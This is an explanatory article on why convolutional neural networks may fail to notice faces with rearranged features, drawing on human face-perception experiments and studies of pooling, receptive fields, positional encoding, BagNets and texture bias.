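# Why convolutional neural networks miss rearranged facial features, and what this shows about their robustness

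## What a rearranged face tests

If you swap the mouth and one eye in a photograph of a face, a person sees straight away that it is wrong, even though all the parts are still there. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that recognises images by applying the same small learned filters at every position, layer after layer, supposedly still labels the picture a face. CNNs became the standard tool of image recognition after 2012, and many systems still use them, so the claim has attracted much attention and a nickname, the Picasso problem. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022), a survey of a rival kind of network, describes a general failing in which typical networks often still identify an object when all its parts are present but in the wrong spatial relationship.

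The claim usually comes with a picture but no measurement. The Towards Data Science tutorial *Demystifying “Matrix Capsules with EM Routing”*, for example, shows a face with an eye, the nose and an ear out of place and asserts that a CNN would consider it a face, without running one on the picture. The claim may still be true, but checking it requires specifying which network is used, which output counts as "face", and exactly how the face was altered.

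### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three if it is in colour). The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. Suppose the weights are +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. If the pixels under the left column have brightness 9 and those under the right have brightness 2, the sum is 27 − 6 = 21. On an evenly grey patch, the sum is 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the left. The network slides the filter across the image and repeats the sum at every position. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, shows how strongly the filter responds at each place. Training adjusts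 the weights over many labelled images to reduce the errors in the network's final answers.

A pooling step usually comes next. It replaces the responses in a small region, perhaps two by two, with their maximum or average, which shrinks the map and discards the exact position of a response within the region. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of shrunken maps. A unit there has a larger receptive field, meaning the region of the original image that can affect it, and can respond to combinations of edges. *What is not where* (2018) describes the typical sequence as alternating feature maps and pooling, until a fully connected layer computes the prediction. In a network for recognising faces, according to *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* (2022), the early layers detect edges and the deeper ones detect eyes, noses or an entire face. A unit whose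 receptive field covers an entire face could in principle respond to the layout as well as to the parts, so this sequence of steps doesn't by itself show whether a network will miss a rearrangement.

The fully connected layer uses a separate set of weights for each label to combine all its inputs into a score, and the label with the highest score is the output. The list of numbers that enters this layer, often hundreds or thousands long, is the image's embedding. Face-recognition systems commonly skip the labels and compare embeddings directly by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

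### What "arrangement" means in a face

Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, take their central distinction, between first-order and second-order relations, from the psychologists Diamond and Carey. First-order relations are the basic layout of a face, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. Second-order relations are the distances and exact positions, such as the gap between the eyes. Every normal face has the same first-order relations, so they help people recognise that something is a face but not whose face it is. To identify the person, people are thought to rely on the second-order relations and the features themselves. Swapping a mouth and an eye breaks the first-order relations, while moving the eyes a few millimetres further apart changes only the second-order ones.

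Holistic processing is a claim about the perceiver, unlike the two kinds of relation, which describe the picture. *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing* (McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a very strong perceptual integration across the whole face, such that altering one region can strikingly change how the other regions look. Researchers agree less about how the brain represents the whole face. On one view, it stores a face as a template with no separate parts. Piepers and Robbins think this is unworkable because the brain would need many templates for each person to cover changes in viewpoint, expression and hairstyle. They favour a whole-face process that runs in parallel with a part-by-part one. Researchers also disagree about whether the whole-face representation includes the shapes of the features or only the spacing between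 them.

### The tests on people

The simplest manipulation is to turn the face upside down. In Yin's 1969 experiment, described in *Expert Face Processing* (Schwaninger, Carbon and Leder, 2003), people learned pictures of faces, airplanes, houses and stick figures and then had to recognise them. Of the four, faces were the easiest to recognise upright and the hardest upside down. In *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) ran a modern version with 202 young adults, who saw a face for 400 milliseconds and then tried to pick the same person out of three faces photographed from another angle. They were right 78.6% of the time with upright faces and 53.6% with inverted ones, where guessing would give 33%. But inversion also makes other objects somewhat harder to recognise, so Piepers and Robbins count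 it only as an indirect measure of holistic processing.

For the Thatcher illusion, published in 1980, Thompson took a photograph of Margaret Thatcher and rotated only the eyes and mouth in place. The result looks grotesque upright but more or less normal when the whole picture is upside down. McKone and colleagues add that people who know the trick can learn to spot an altered face even when it is inverted, but it still doesn't look bizarre to them.

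Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987) demonstrated the composite face effect by joining the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another and timing how long people took to name the person in one half. When the halves line up, they fuse into what looks like a new person, and naming slows down. Sliding one half sideways removes the illusion, although the picture contains the same information. To use strangers' faces, later experimenters showed people two composites and asked whether the top halves were the same. In Leong and colleagues' version, each composite appeared for a fifth of a second and the bottom halves always differed. When the top halves were identical, people said so on 81.0% of trials with misaligned halves and 74.2% with aligned ones, a composite effect of 6.8 percentage points.

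In the part-whole effect, by contrast, the rest of the face helps people recognize a part. Tanaka and Farah (1993) had people learn whole faces and then choose, for instance, which of two noses belonged to a face they had learned. Sometimes the noses appeared alone, and sometimes each appeared in an otherwise identical face. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues report in *Holistic face perception* that accuracy was 65% for isolated parts and 77% for parts in the face. For houses the figures were 81% and 79%, so the context didn't help. According to Schwaninger and colleagues, it also didn't help people who had learned inverted or scrambled faces, which suggests that people process a face with its features out of order roughly as they process a house. Behrmann and colleagues also point out that 65% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so people must have some access to the parts too.

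In the test closest to the exchanged mouth and eye, people decide whether a face is intact or jumbled. Lewis and Edmonds (2003) describe two examples in *Face detection*. Valentine and Bruce (1986) rearranged the internal features and found that people decided faster for typical faces than for distinctive ones, and for upright faces than for inverted ones. Cooper and Wojan (2000) replaced one feature with another, such as a mouth with an eye, and found that raising just one eye from its natural position slowed decisions.

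There is a wrinkle here, and it makes the human side less tidy than the usual telling. Nothdurft (1993) asked people to find an intact schematic face in an array of jumbled ones, and the search took longer the more jumbled faces there were. Brown and colleagues got much the same result with real faces. Yet a face among ordinary objects does jump out, as Lewis and Edmonds and another laboratory both found. One reading is that a jumbled face comes close to satisfying whatever first draws human attention to faces, and that checking the layout takes a further look. (Other readings are possible, since jumbled faces also resemble intact ones far more than a chair does.)

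### Do the tests measure one thing?

A single holistic mechanism probably doesn't explain the inversion, part-whole and composite effects. If it did, people with a large effect on one test would tend to have large effects on the others. Leong and colleagues found that the inversion and part-whole effects were only weakly correlated (0.19). The composite effect was unrelated to either (0.01 and −0.12) and, unlike the other two, didn't predict how well people remembered faces. These correlations may understate the true relationships, because the effect scores are only modestly reliable and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Leong and colleagues also note that the tests may group together by the kind of response they require, since the inversion, part-whole and memory tests always had the right face or feature on the screen, while half of the composite trials had no match.

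Even the composite effect may not be a single effect. *The Composite Face Illusion* (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017) reviews two rival experimental designs. In the older one, the halves that people must ignore always differ, and in the newer "complete" one they sometimes match. Scores from the two do not correlate. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, Cheng and Little (2025) drew simple faces that varied in eye separation and lip height, and confirmed that these produced a composite effect. They then used response times to test whether people pool the two halves into a single decision, and found no sign that they do. In the best model, people processed the halves one after the other on some trials and at the same time on others. McKone and colleagues found composite effects with inverted faces in some conditions, although inverted faces do not produce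 the illusion itself. They attribute these effects to the width of the viewer's attention, and advise running the inverted version every time.

A positive result on one test therefore shows only how a network performs on that test. Researchers have since tested CNNs on several of them, and the results depend on the network's training. A composite effect in a network would not show that it perceives faces as wholes, just as the effect does not quite show this for people.

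### What the network has to answer, and what happened to the face

"The CNN still reports a face" can mean at least four things, and the right answer for a face with its mouth and one eye swapped is different for each.

- *Is this a face?* This is detection. The right answer is no, or at least "not a proper one".
- *Whose face is it?* Here somebody has already decided that there is a face. Moving Barack Obama's mouth does not turn him into someone else, so a face-trained network, one that has learned to tell individuals apart, is arguably correct if it still answers "Obama".
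- *What object is it?* An object-trained network picks from a fixed list of category names. It has no way to reply that the parts are in the wrong order, and an unchanged label can hide a large drop in the winning score.
- *How similar are the two embeddings?* This yields a number, and the number needs a yardstick. A cosine similarity of 0.90 between the intact and the rearranged face sounds damning. If photographs of two different people typically score 0.95, though, the rearrangement moved the embedding further than a change of person would.

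The ways of altering the face differ as much as the questions do.

| Alteration | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged parts | Mouth, nose or eyes trade places, which breaks first-order relations | Each part, whole and upright |
| Turned parts (the Thatcher face) | Eyes and mouth rotate on the spot | The place of every part |
| Misaligned halves | One half slides sideways, which breaks relations across the join | Relations within each half |
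| Inverted whole | The entire image turns by 180 degrees | Every distance between parts |
| Shuffled tiles | Squares of a grid trade places | Whatever fits inside one tile |

A network can react to some of these changes without using the arrangement of the features. An upside-down eye is a different local pattern from an upright one, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that convolution is not built to handle rotation, meaning that rotating the input does not simply rotate the feature map. A network's output might therefore change a lot for a Thatcher face, or be wrong for an inverted one, only because its eye filters have stopped responding. With tile shuffling, accuracy may fall because the parts are damaged, since the cuts may run through an eye and the joins add edges that were not in the photograph. Exchanging whole, upright parts is the cleanest test of the five, provided that the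 pasting leaves no visible seams.

Rearranged faces also come up in arguments about adversarial examples, a better-known weakness of these networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually by a change too small to alter what a person sees. By contrast, rearranging a face makes a change that is obvious to a person, while the model's answer supposedly stays the same. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues nonetheless cite adversarial examples as further support for the view that CNNs do not parse images as people do, which leaves open whether the two failures have the same cause.

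## What convolution and pooling do with the position of a part

Geoffrey Hinton made the classic objection to CNNs in lectures in 2012 and 2013, and it was narrower than the version that now circulates. *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, by Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, gave two reasons why CNNs were "doomed". First, they cannot apply what they have learned about geometry to very different viewpoints. Second, sub-sampling, the shrinking of feature maps by pooling, loses the exact position of a nose relative to a mouth, which a network needs to recognise whose face it is.

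So Hinton was talking about identity and what psychologists call second-order relations. He did not claim on the slide that a CNN would accept a face with its mouth where an eye should be. He also conceded that letting the pooling regions overlap "mitigates" the loss, a point that retellings tend to omit. A year later, *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (Hinton, 2013) repeated the slide almost word for word, but said that overlap only "helps a bit".

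Pooling discards some information about a part's position, and overlapping the pooling regions preserves a little more of it. Suppose pooling takes the maximum over positions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 in a single row. A nose response at position 3 then gives the same output as one at position 4. If the regions are instead 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, a response at 2 reaches only the first region, a response at 3 reaches the first and second, and a response at 4 reaches only the second. Each position from 2 to 6 now produces a different output. But this works only for an isolated response, since noses at 2 and 4 together produce the same output as one nose at 3.

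### Why global pooling cannot register order

Many CNNs go much further than pooling over two or three positions. After the last convolution they average each feature map over the whole image, a step called global average pooling. Suppose the last maps have N positions, and write h₁, h₂, …, h_N for the lists of responses at those positions, with one number per map in each list. The embedding is their average:

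h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Reordering the lists does not change their sum, so h̄ stays the same, and so does any label computed from h̄ alone. The same argument applies to a global maximum.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) shows that if the final layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by weights and adds a constant, the image's score for a category is the average of the scores the layer would give each position separately. Karjauv computed these separate scores for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer CNN, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 94.3% of images, the correct category scored highest in at least one position on the object, but it did so in only 33.7% of all positions on the object. The averaged scores ranked the correct category first for 80.3% of images.

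A simplified face shows how this affects rearranged features. It has three feature maps, one each for eyes, noses and mouths, and each map has three rows and three columns. A 1 marks a detected part, and slashes separate the rows, which are listed from top to bottom. In the rearranged face, the mouth and the eye on the right have swapped places.

| Map | Intact face | Rearranged face | Average, both faces |
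|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1 0 1 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 | 2/9 |
| Nose | 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 | 1/9 |
| Mouth | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 1/9 |

Suppose the final layer computes the face score by multiplying each average by nine, adding the results and subtracting 3. Both faces then score 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1. No choice of weights in that layer could give the two faces different scores, because its inputs are identical for both. Removing the mouth would lower the score to 0, so the score depends on whether the parts are present, but not on where they are.

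The proof requires the network to compute the label from the pooled list alone. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 do not meet this condition, because they pass the final maps to fully connected layers. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) points out that these layers can learn a separate weight for each location, so a mouth response at the top of the map can affect the label differently from one at the bottom.

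### A filter for "eye above mouth"

Even with global pooling, the toy network fails only because its last maps describe single parts. A further convolution before the pooling step can change that, because a filter reads all the maps at once. Let the new filter take the eye map one row up and one column to the left, and the mouth map one row down:

g(row, column) = max(0, eye(row − 1, column − 1) + mouth(row + 1, column) − 1)

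At the centre of the intact face, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the rearranged face, the upper eye still adds 1, but the bottom row has no mouth, so the result is 0. The filter gives 0 everywhere else in both faces, so its map averages 1/9 for the intact face and 0 for the rearranged one. If we add nine times this average to the score and subtract 4 instead of 3, the intact face scores 1 and the rearranged one scores 0.

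A ReLU, a step in nearly all CNNs that replaces negative values with zero, lets a filter respond only when an eye and a mouth are both present at the right offset. Without it, averaging the filter's output map would add up the eye and mouth responses wherever they were, apart from any that fell off the edge. Global pooling then discards where in the image the pair was, which is usually harmless.

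Kayhan and van Gemert ran an experiment close to this toy example. They drew a red and a green block, each four pixels square, on black images 32 pixels wide, and trained a four-layer CNN with global max pooling to classify the images by which colour was on the left. Both classes contain the same parts, so a network that detected only the presence of red and green would be right half the time. One version of the network was right 89.7% of the time, so the layers before the pooling step had evidently learned something about left and right.

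Kayhan and van Gemert deliberately placed red-left pairs near the top of the training images and green-left pairs near the bottom. The version that scored 89.7% couldn't use the pair's height as a clue, because the padding around the image was wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel. With ordinary padding, the network scored 99.8% on images with the same bias and 8.4% when the two heights were swapped. It had mostly learned the easier cue, whether the pair was near the top or the bottom, although the training images also showed the relation between the blocks and the architecture could represent it.

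### Moving image patches is not the same as moving features

The proof permutes positions in the last feature maps, whereas an experimenter cuts up the image and rearranges the patches. The two operations are equivalent only if each unit's receptive field lies inside a single patch that moves as a block. A unit whose receptive field crosses a cut receives part of one patch and part of another, and its response can change for that reason alone. Karjauv makes the related point that positions are not strictly independent, because their receptive fields overlap.

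How far a receptive field reaches is a matter of arithmetic. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backwards from a single unit in the last layer. Let k be the width of a layer's filter or pooling region, and s its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. If the unit depends on r positions in a layer's output, then it depends on

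s × r + (k − s)

positions in that layer's input. Starting from r = 1 and repeating this down to the image gives the width of the receptive field in pixels. Equivalently, each layer adds (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all the layers before it, and the total starts from 1.

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutions, each three pixels wide with stride 1, in blocks of two, two, three, three and three. After each block, a pooling step of width 2 and stride 2 halves the map's width and height. The receptive field starts at 1 pixel wide. The first block adds 5 pixels, 2 from each convolution and 1 from the pooling. Every contribution doubles in the second block, which adds 10, and the later blocks add 28, 56 and 112. The total is 212 pixels, almost the width of the network's usual 224-pixel input. Araujo and colleagues list the same figure, and they give 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for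 the deeper ResNet-152, far more than the width of the whole image.

In these networks, nearly every unit in the last layer takes input from both sides of a cut in a shuffled image, so the exact equality fails. It comes closer to holding in BagNets, which restrict each unit to a small patch. The failure does not mean that the networks register the arrangement, since the joins alone, or a mouth that now lies next to hair, could change their output.

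A pixel inside the receptive field can also have little influence on the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute this to the number of paths from each pixel to the unit. For example, ten layers of three-pixel-wide filters with equal weights, applied along a single row, give a receptive field 21 pixels wide. Of the 59,049 paths to the unit, 8,953 start at the middle pixel and only one starts at each end pixel. Influence therefore falls away from the centre roughly in a bell curve. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to that number.

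They also measured the effect in real networks by calculating how much a unit's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In a ResNet that labels every pixel of a street scene, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards. Another ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, yet its effective field did not fill the image even after training.

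These measurements weaken the reply that a modern CNN "covers the whole face anyway", since a unit centred on the nose may depend far less on the chin and forehead than its theoretical receptive field suggests. However, they do not support the strong version of Hinton's objection. In a face 200 pixels tall, the eyes and mouth are perhaps 70 pixels apart, which would fit within a 150-pixel field. The field also grew during training, so its size is partly learned.

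### Position leaks in at the edges

Convolution applies the same filter everywhere, but most CNNs still have some information about where in the image a feature is. They surround their maps with a border of zeros before each convolution to keep the maps from shrinking. This border, called zero padding, provides information about position because it makes the edge of the image detectable.

Kayhan and van Gemert showed that a convolutional network can use a patch's position even when it ends in a global maximum, which discards position. Their network had one layer with one filter five pixels wide, and it learned to tell perfectly whether an identical patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner. The filter learns to respond a little above and to the left of the patch. That response lands on the map when the patch is in the bottom right corner, but it would fall outside the map, and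 so is lost, when the patch is in the top left. The global maximum is therefore high for the bottom right corner and low for the top left.

In deep networks, the effect extends far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert added increasingly wide black borders around the image, and a ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. That is wider than the distance from any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image to its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels.

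Networks trained only to name objects also learn information about position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. The layer could do this only if the maps held information about position. Its output had a correlation with the correct picture of 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer had only the image to work from. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 cut the correlation to 0.38, though some of that drop may be general disruption, because the network had been trained with padding. A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that zero padding drives the encoding of position and that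 networks without padding do not encode it.

Position can survive global average pooling because the network stores it in which maps respond. One map might respond to something in the upper left and another to the same thing in the lower right. Averaging ignores the order of values within each map but keeps the two maps separate. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing small photographs on a black grid and training a network to name the occupied cell after global pooling. The network identified the correct cell 100% of the time, even with 49 cells. When they randomly shuffled the order of the maps after pooling, during both training and testing, accuracy on 49 cells fell to 21.4%. Padding with reflected or repeated edge pixels gave much the same results as padding with zeros, so the zeros are not essential.

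None of this contradicts the proof, which assumes that the responses move unchanged. If an eye near the bottom of the image activates different maps from an eye near the top, then moving it changes the responses. But absolute position is different from arrangement, which is the position of features relative to one another. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* explicitly sets arrangement aside as a separate subject. Absolute position can nearly stand in for arrangement when every face is centred and scaled in the same way, because a mouth in the upper third of the image is then in the wrong place. It helps much less when a face can appear anywhere in a photograph.

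### Is pooling really to blame?

If pooling between the layers caused the loss, networks without it should keep more information about position. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) compared networks with and without pooling in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. They warped ImageNet photographs by moving a grid of control points up to 10 pixels in each direction, then measured how much each layer's responses changed, relative to the typical difference between its responses to two unrelated photographs.

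Before training, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to the warping, as Hinton and everyone else expected. After training, the difference had almost vanished, because the pooling networks had become more sensitive and the networks without pooling had learned to be stable. Ruderman and colleagues attribute most of this to the smoothness of the filters. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar blurs its input a little, much as pooling does, and tasks with stronger warping produced smoother filters.

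The networks in this study were all variants of VGG, and a 10-pixel warp is a much smaller change than exchanging a mouth and an eye. But the result is important for the small displacements that Hinton's argument is about. How much precision a network discards seems to depend more on what the task rewards than on whether the network has pooling layers.

### What happens when the later layers lose spatial order

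In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) removed spatial order from convolutional networks. Their main tests used VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel-wide images in 100 categories. In one method, they randomly shuffled the positions in each feature map before each of the later convolutions, with a new shuffle every time the network ran. In the other, they applied global average pooling early and replaced the remaining convolutions with fully connected layers. They tested each network under the same conditions it was trained in.

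The second column below shows how wide a region of the image a unit can depend on just before spatial order is lost. The values come from the recurrence given earlier, assuming VGG-16's usual layer order.

| Convolutions without spatial order | Receptive field before that point | Accuracy with shuffling | Accuracy with early pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.10% | 74.10% |
| Last 4 of 13 | 76 pixels | 74.07% | 73.84% |
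| Last 7 of 13 | 32 pixels | 71.44% | 70.69% |
| Last 10 of 13 | 10 pixels | 57.05% | 56.84% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that spatial information in the later layers is not necessary for good classification, and the table bears them out. It would be a mistake to read it as "the network does not need arrangement", however. The images are only 32 pixels wide. In the second and third rows, units can already cover the full width of the image before any shuffling happens, so the earlier layers have had the chance to register the layout. Only in the last row does the network have to work from small fragments, and there accuracy drops by 17 points. (That 57% is still remarkable, given that guessing would yield 1%.)

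A network that can manage without spatial order may still rely on it when it is available. When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 normally and shuffled the feature maps in its last four convolutional layers only at test time, accuracy fell from 74.10% to 23.49%. Part of this drop, however, came from shuffling each feature map independently, which separates responses that belonged to the same place, such as the colour and the outline of one eye. Rearranging a face does not separate these responses.

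On full-size ImageNet photographs, the evidence covers much less of the network. Shuffling the last 8% of VGG-16's layers, a single convolution, changed its accuracy from 72.96% to 73.51%. Shuffling 6% of ResNet-50's layers lowered its accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%, and replacing the last 10% of ResNet-152's layers with early pooling lowered its accuracy from 77.66% to 76.93%.

How much shuffling reduces performance also depends on the task. Fan and colleagues trained an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, and shuffled the last layer of the ResNet-50 inside it. The detector's mean average precision, which measures both the boxes and the names, fell from 50% to 34%. Almost all of the drop came from worse boxes. The share of predictions with the right category but a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%, while the share with the right category, regardless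 of the box, hardly changed (73.3% and 73.7%).

Spatial order matters far more in the early layers, where filters pick out edges and other local features. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the image itself, differently each time, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 16.02%. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan applied the same permutation to every training and test image, so a network could in principle learn to undo it. A similar CNN still fell from 88.9% to 57.3% on CIFAR-10. A network made only of fully connected layers, whose design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, scored 59.3% with or without the permutation.

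The filters apparently have to learn little, if anything, of these spatial patterns. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each convolution into a part that combines neighbouring positions within one map and a part that combines different maps at one position. They left the first part at its random starting values and trained only the second. The resulting ResNets came close to fully trained ones on both ImageNet and the small CIFAR images, and the gap closed as the networks got wider. But when they replaced the random spatial filters with ones that pass each position through unchanged, performance collapsed. Such a network is close to the extreme case of the permutation proof, in which receptive fields shrink towards single pixels and little is left but a tally of colours.

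Convolution followed by pooling lets a network ignore how parts are arranged but does not force it to. The same layers can learn to detect an eye, a nose and a mouth separately, or to respond to an eye above a mouth. Which they learn depends on what helps the network predict the labels of its training images.

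## Why training on photographs favours local features

Training changes a network's weights only in response to its errors. For each photograph, the network turns its category scores into probabilities, and training pushes up the correct category's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that category. If striped fur alone brings a photograph of a tiger to p = 0.99, the push is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5. A filter that detects where the ears sit relative to the eyes could still develop, but training would do little to produce it. How much this matters depends on how well local features alone predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

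### What small patches can do alone

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well local features alone can classify photographs by building networks that can use nothing else. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with most of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter doesn't enlarge the receptive field, so each unit in the last layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version.

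The network turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear layer converts that list into a score for every category, using the same weights for every patch. The network then averages each category's scores over all the patches and picks the category with the highest average. Karjauv found the same averaging in an ordinary ResNet-50, but there the scores at each position can depend on the whole image. In a BagNet, nothing outside a patch can affect its scores, so if an eye and a mouth are too far apart to share a patch, the network cannot detect which is above the other once the scores are averaged.

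The top-1 accuracies of the BagNets below come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). The other accuracies come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

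| Network | Patch as a share of the image | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 55.1% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 76.1% | 92.9% |

Guessing among 1,000 categories would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%. BagNet-17 does about as well as AlexNet, and the best hand-designed bag-of-features systems had reached about 75% top-5. ResNet-50 leads BagNet-33 by 15 points. The arrangement of parts could account for at most that much on this task, and some of the lead must come from single parts wider than 33 pixels.

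Because each patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches determined the classification. BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. They recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and flamingos by their beaks. These features predict ImageNet labels well, and a network can use them without representing how the parts of a fish or a bird are arranged.

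### How closely ordinary CNNs resemble BagNets

A BagNet's accuracy shows that arrangement is largely unnecessary for ImageNet, but not that ordinary CNNs ignore it. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary CNNs in several ways. The category scores of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88. But Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that two networks can reach similar scores in different ways.

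They also scrambled the images with an algorithm that synthesises a new image with nearly the same feature statistics as the original. These statistics record which features occur together but not where they occur. People find many of the resulting images hard to recognise because the overall shapes are gone, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% (presumably top-5, since its top-1 accuracy is about 73%). The test is lenient, though, because the algorithm preserves the statistics that a VGG network computes. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, another family of deep CNNs.

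A further test measured interactions between distant parts of an image. Suppose that covering an eye lowers the score for "face" by 2 and covering the mouth lowers it by 3. In a BagNet, covering both must lower it by exactly 5 if they are far enough apart. In a network that responds to the eye and mouth as a pair, covering either one destroys the pair, so the separate drops both include that loss and add up to more than the joint drop. Brendel and Bethge covered a quarter of each image with evenly coloured squares, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate drops with the joint drop. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

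The resemblance to BagNet-17 is strongest for VGG-16, a 2014 design, and weakens as networks improve. When Brendel and Bethge covered the hundred small squares that mattered most to BagNet-17, about 13% of the image, the average probability of VGG-16's leading category fell to 0.15. For ResNet-152, it was still 0.37.

The training images matter as much as the network's design. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) trained networks with small receptive fields, froze them, and trained a second CNN on their final feature maps. They gave the second CNN intact maps in one condition and scrambled maps in another. To scramble the maps, they moved the responses to new positions but kept all the responses from each place together. This scrambling avoids the visible seams of tile shuffling and the mixing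 of features that complicates Fan and colleagues' experiments.

On line drawings, which have no texture, the second CNN improved accuracy a great deal when the first network had small receptive fields, and scrambling the maps removed part of that gain. On ImageNet and a set of animal photographs, the second CNN helped only a little with intact maps and not at all with scrambled ones. The same design evidently learns spatial relations when classifying the images requires them. Scrambling also affected some ImageNet categories much more than others, so even a single network may use arrangement for some objects and not others.

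### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether CNNs recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But the networks' training had not included such pictures, so the poor results could reflect unfamiliarity. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image, for example, has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

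They made 1,280 such cue-conflict images from 16 categories and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" counts as a texture answer, and all other answers drop out. If a model gives n_s shape answers and n_t texture answers, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. CNNs trained on ImageNet had lower shape biases: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

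Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training images. To make Stylized-ImageNet, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the label. The texture of these images has almost nothing to do with the category, so a network has to learn other features. BagNet-9 reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0% when trained and tested on them, against 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised this to 76.7%, slightly better than the standard network.

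### Why shape bias is hard to interpret

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it can rise even if the network uses shape no better. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 20 images out of 100 and the texture answer for 70. Its shape bias is 20/90, or 22%. If damage to its texture recognition leaves it with only 5 texture answers, its shape bias becomes 20/25, or 80%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

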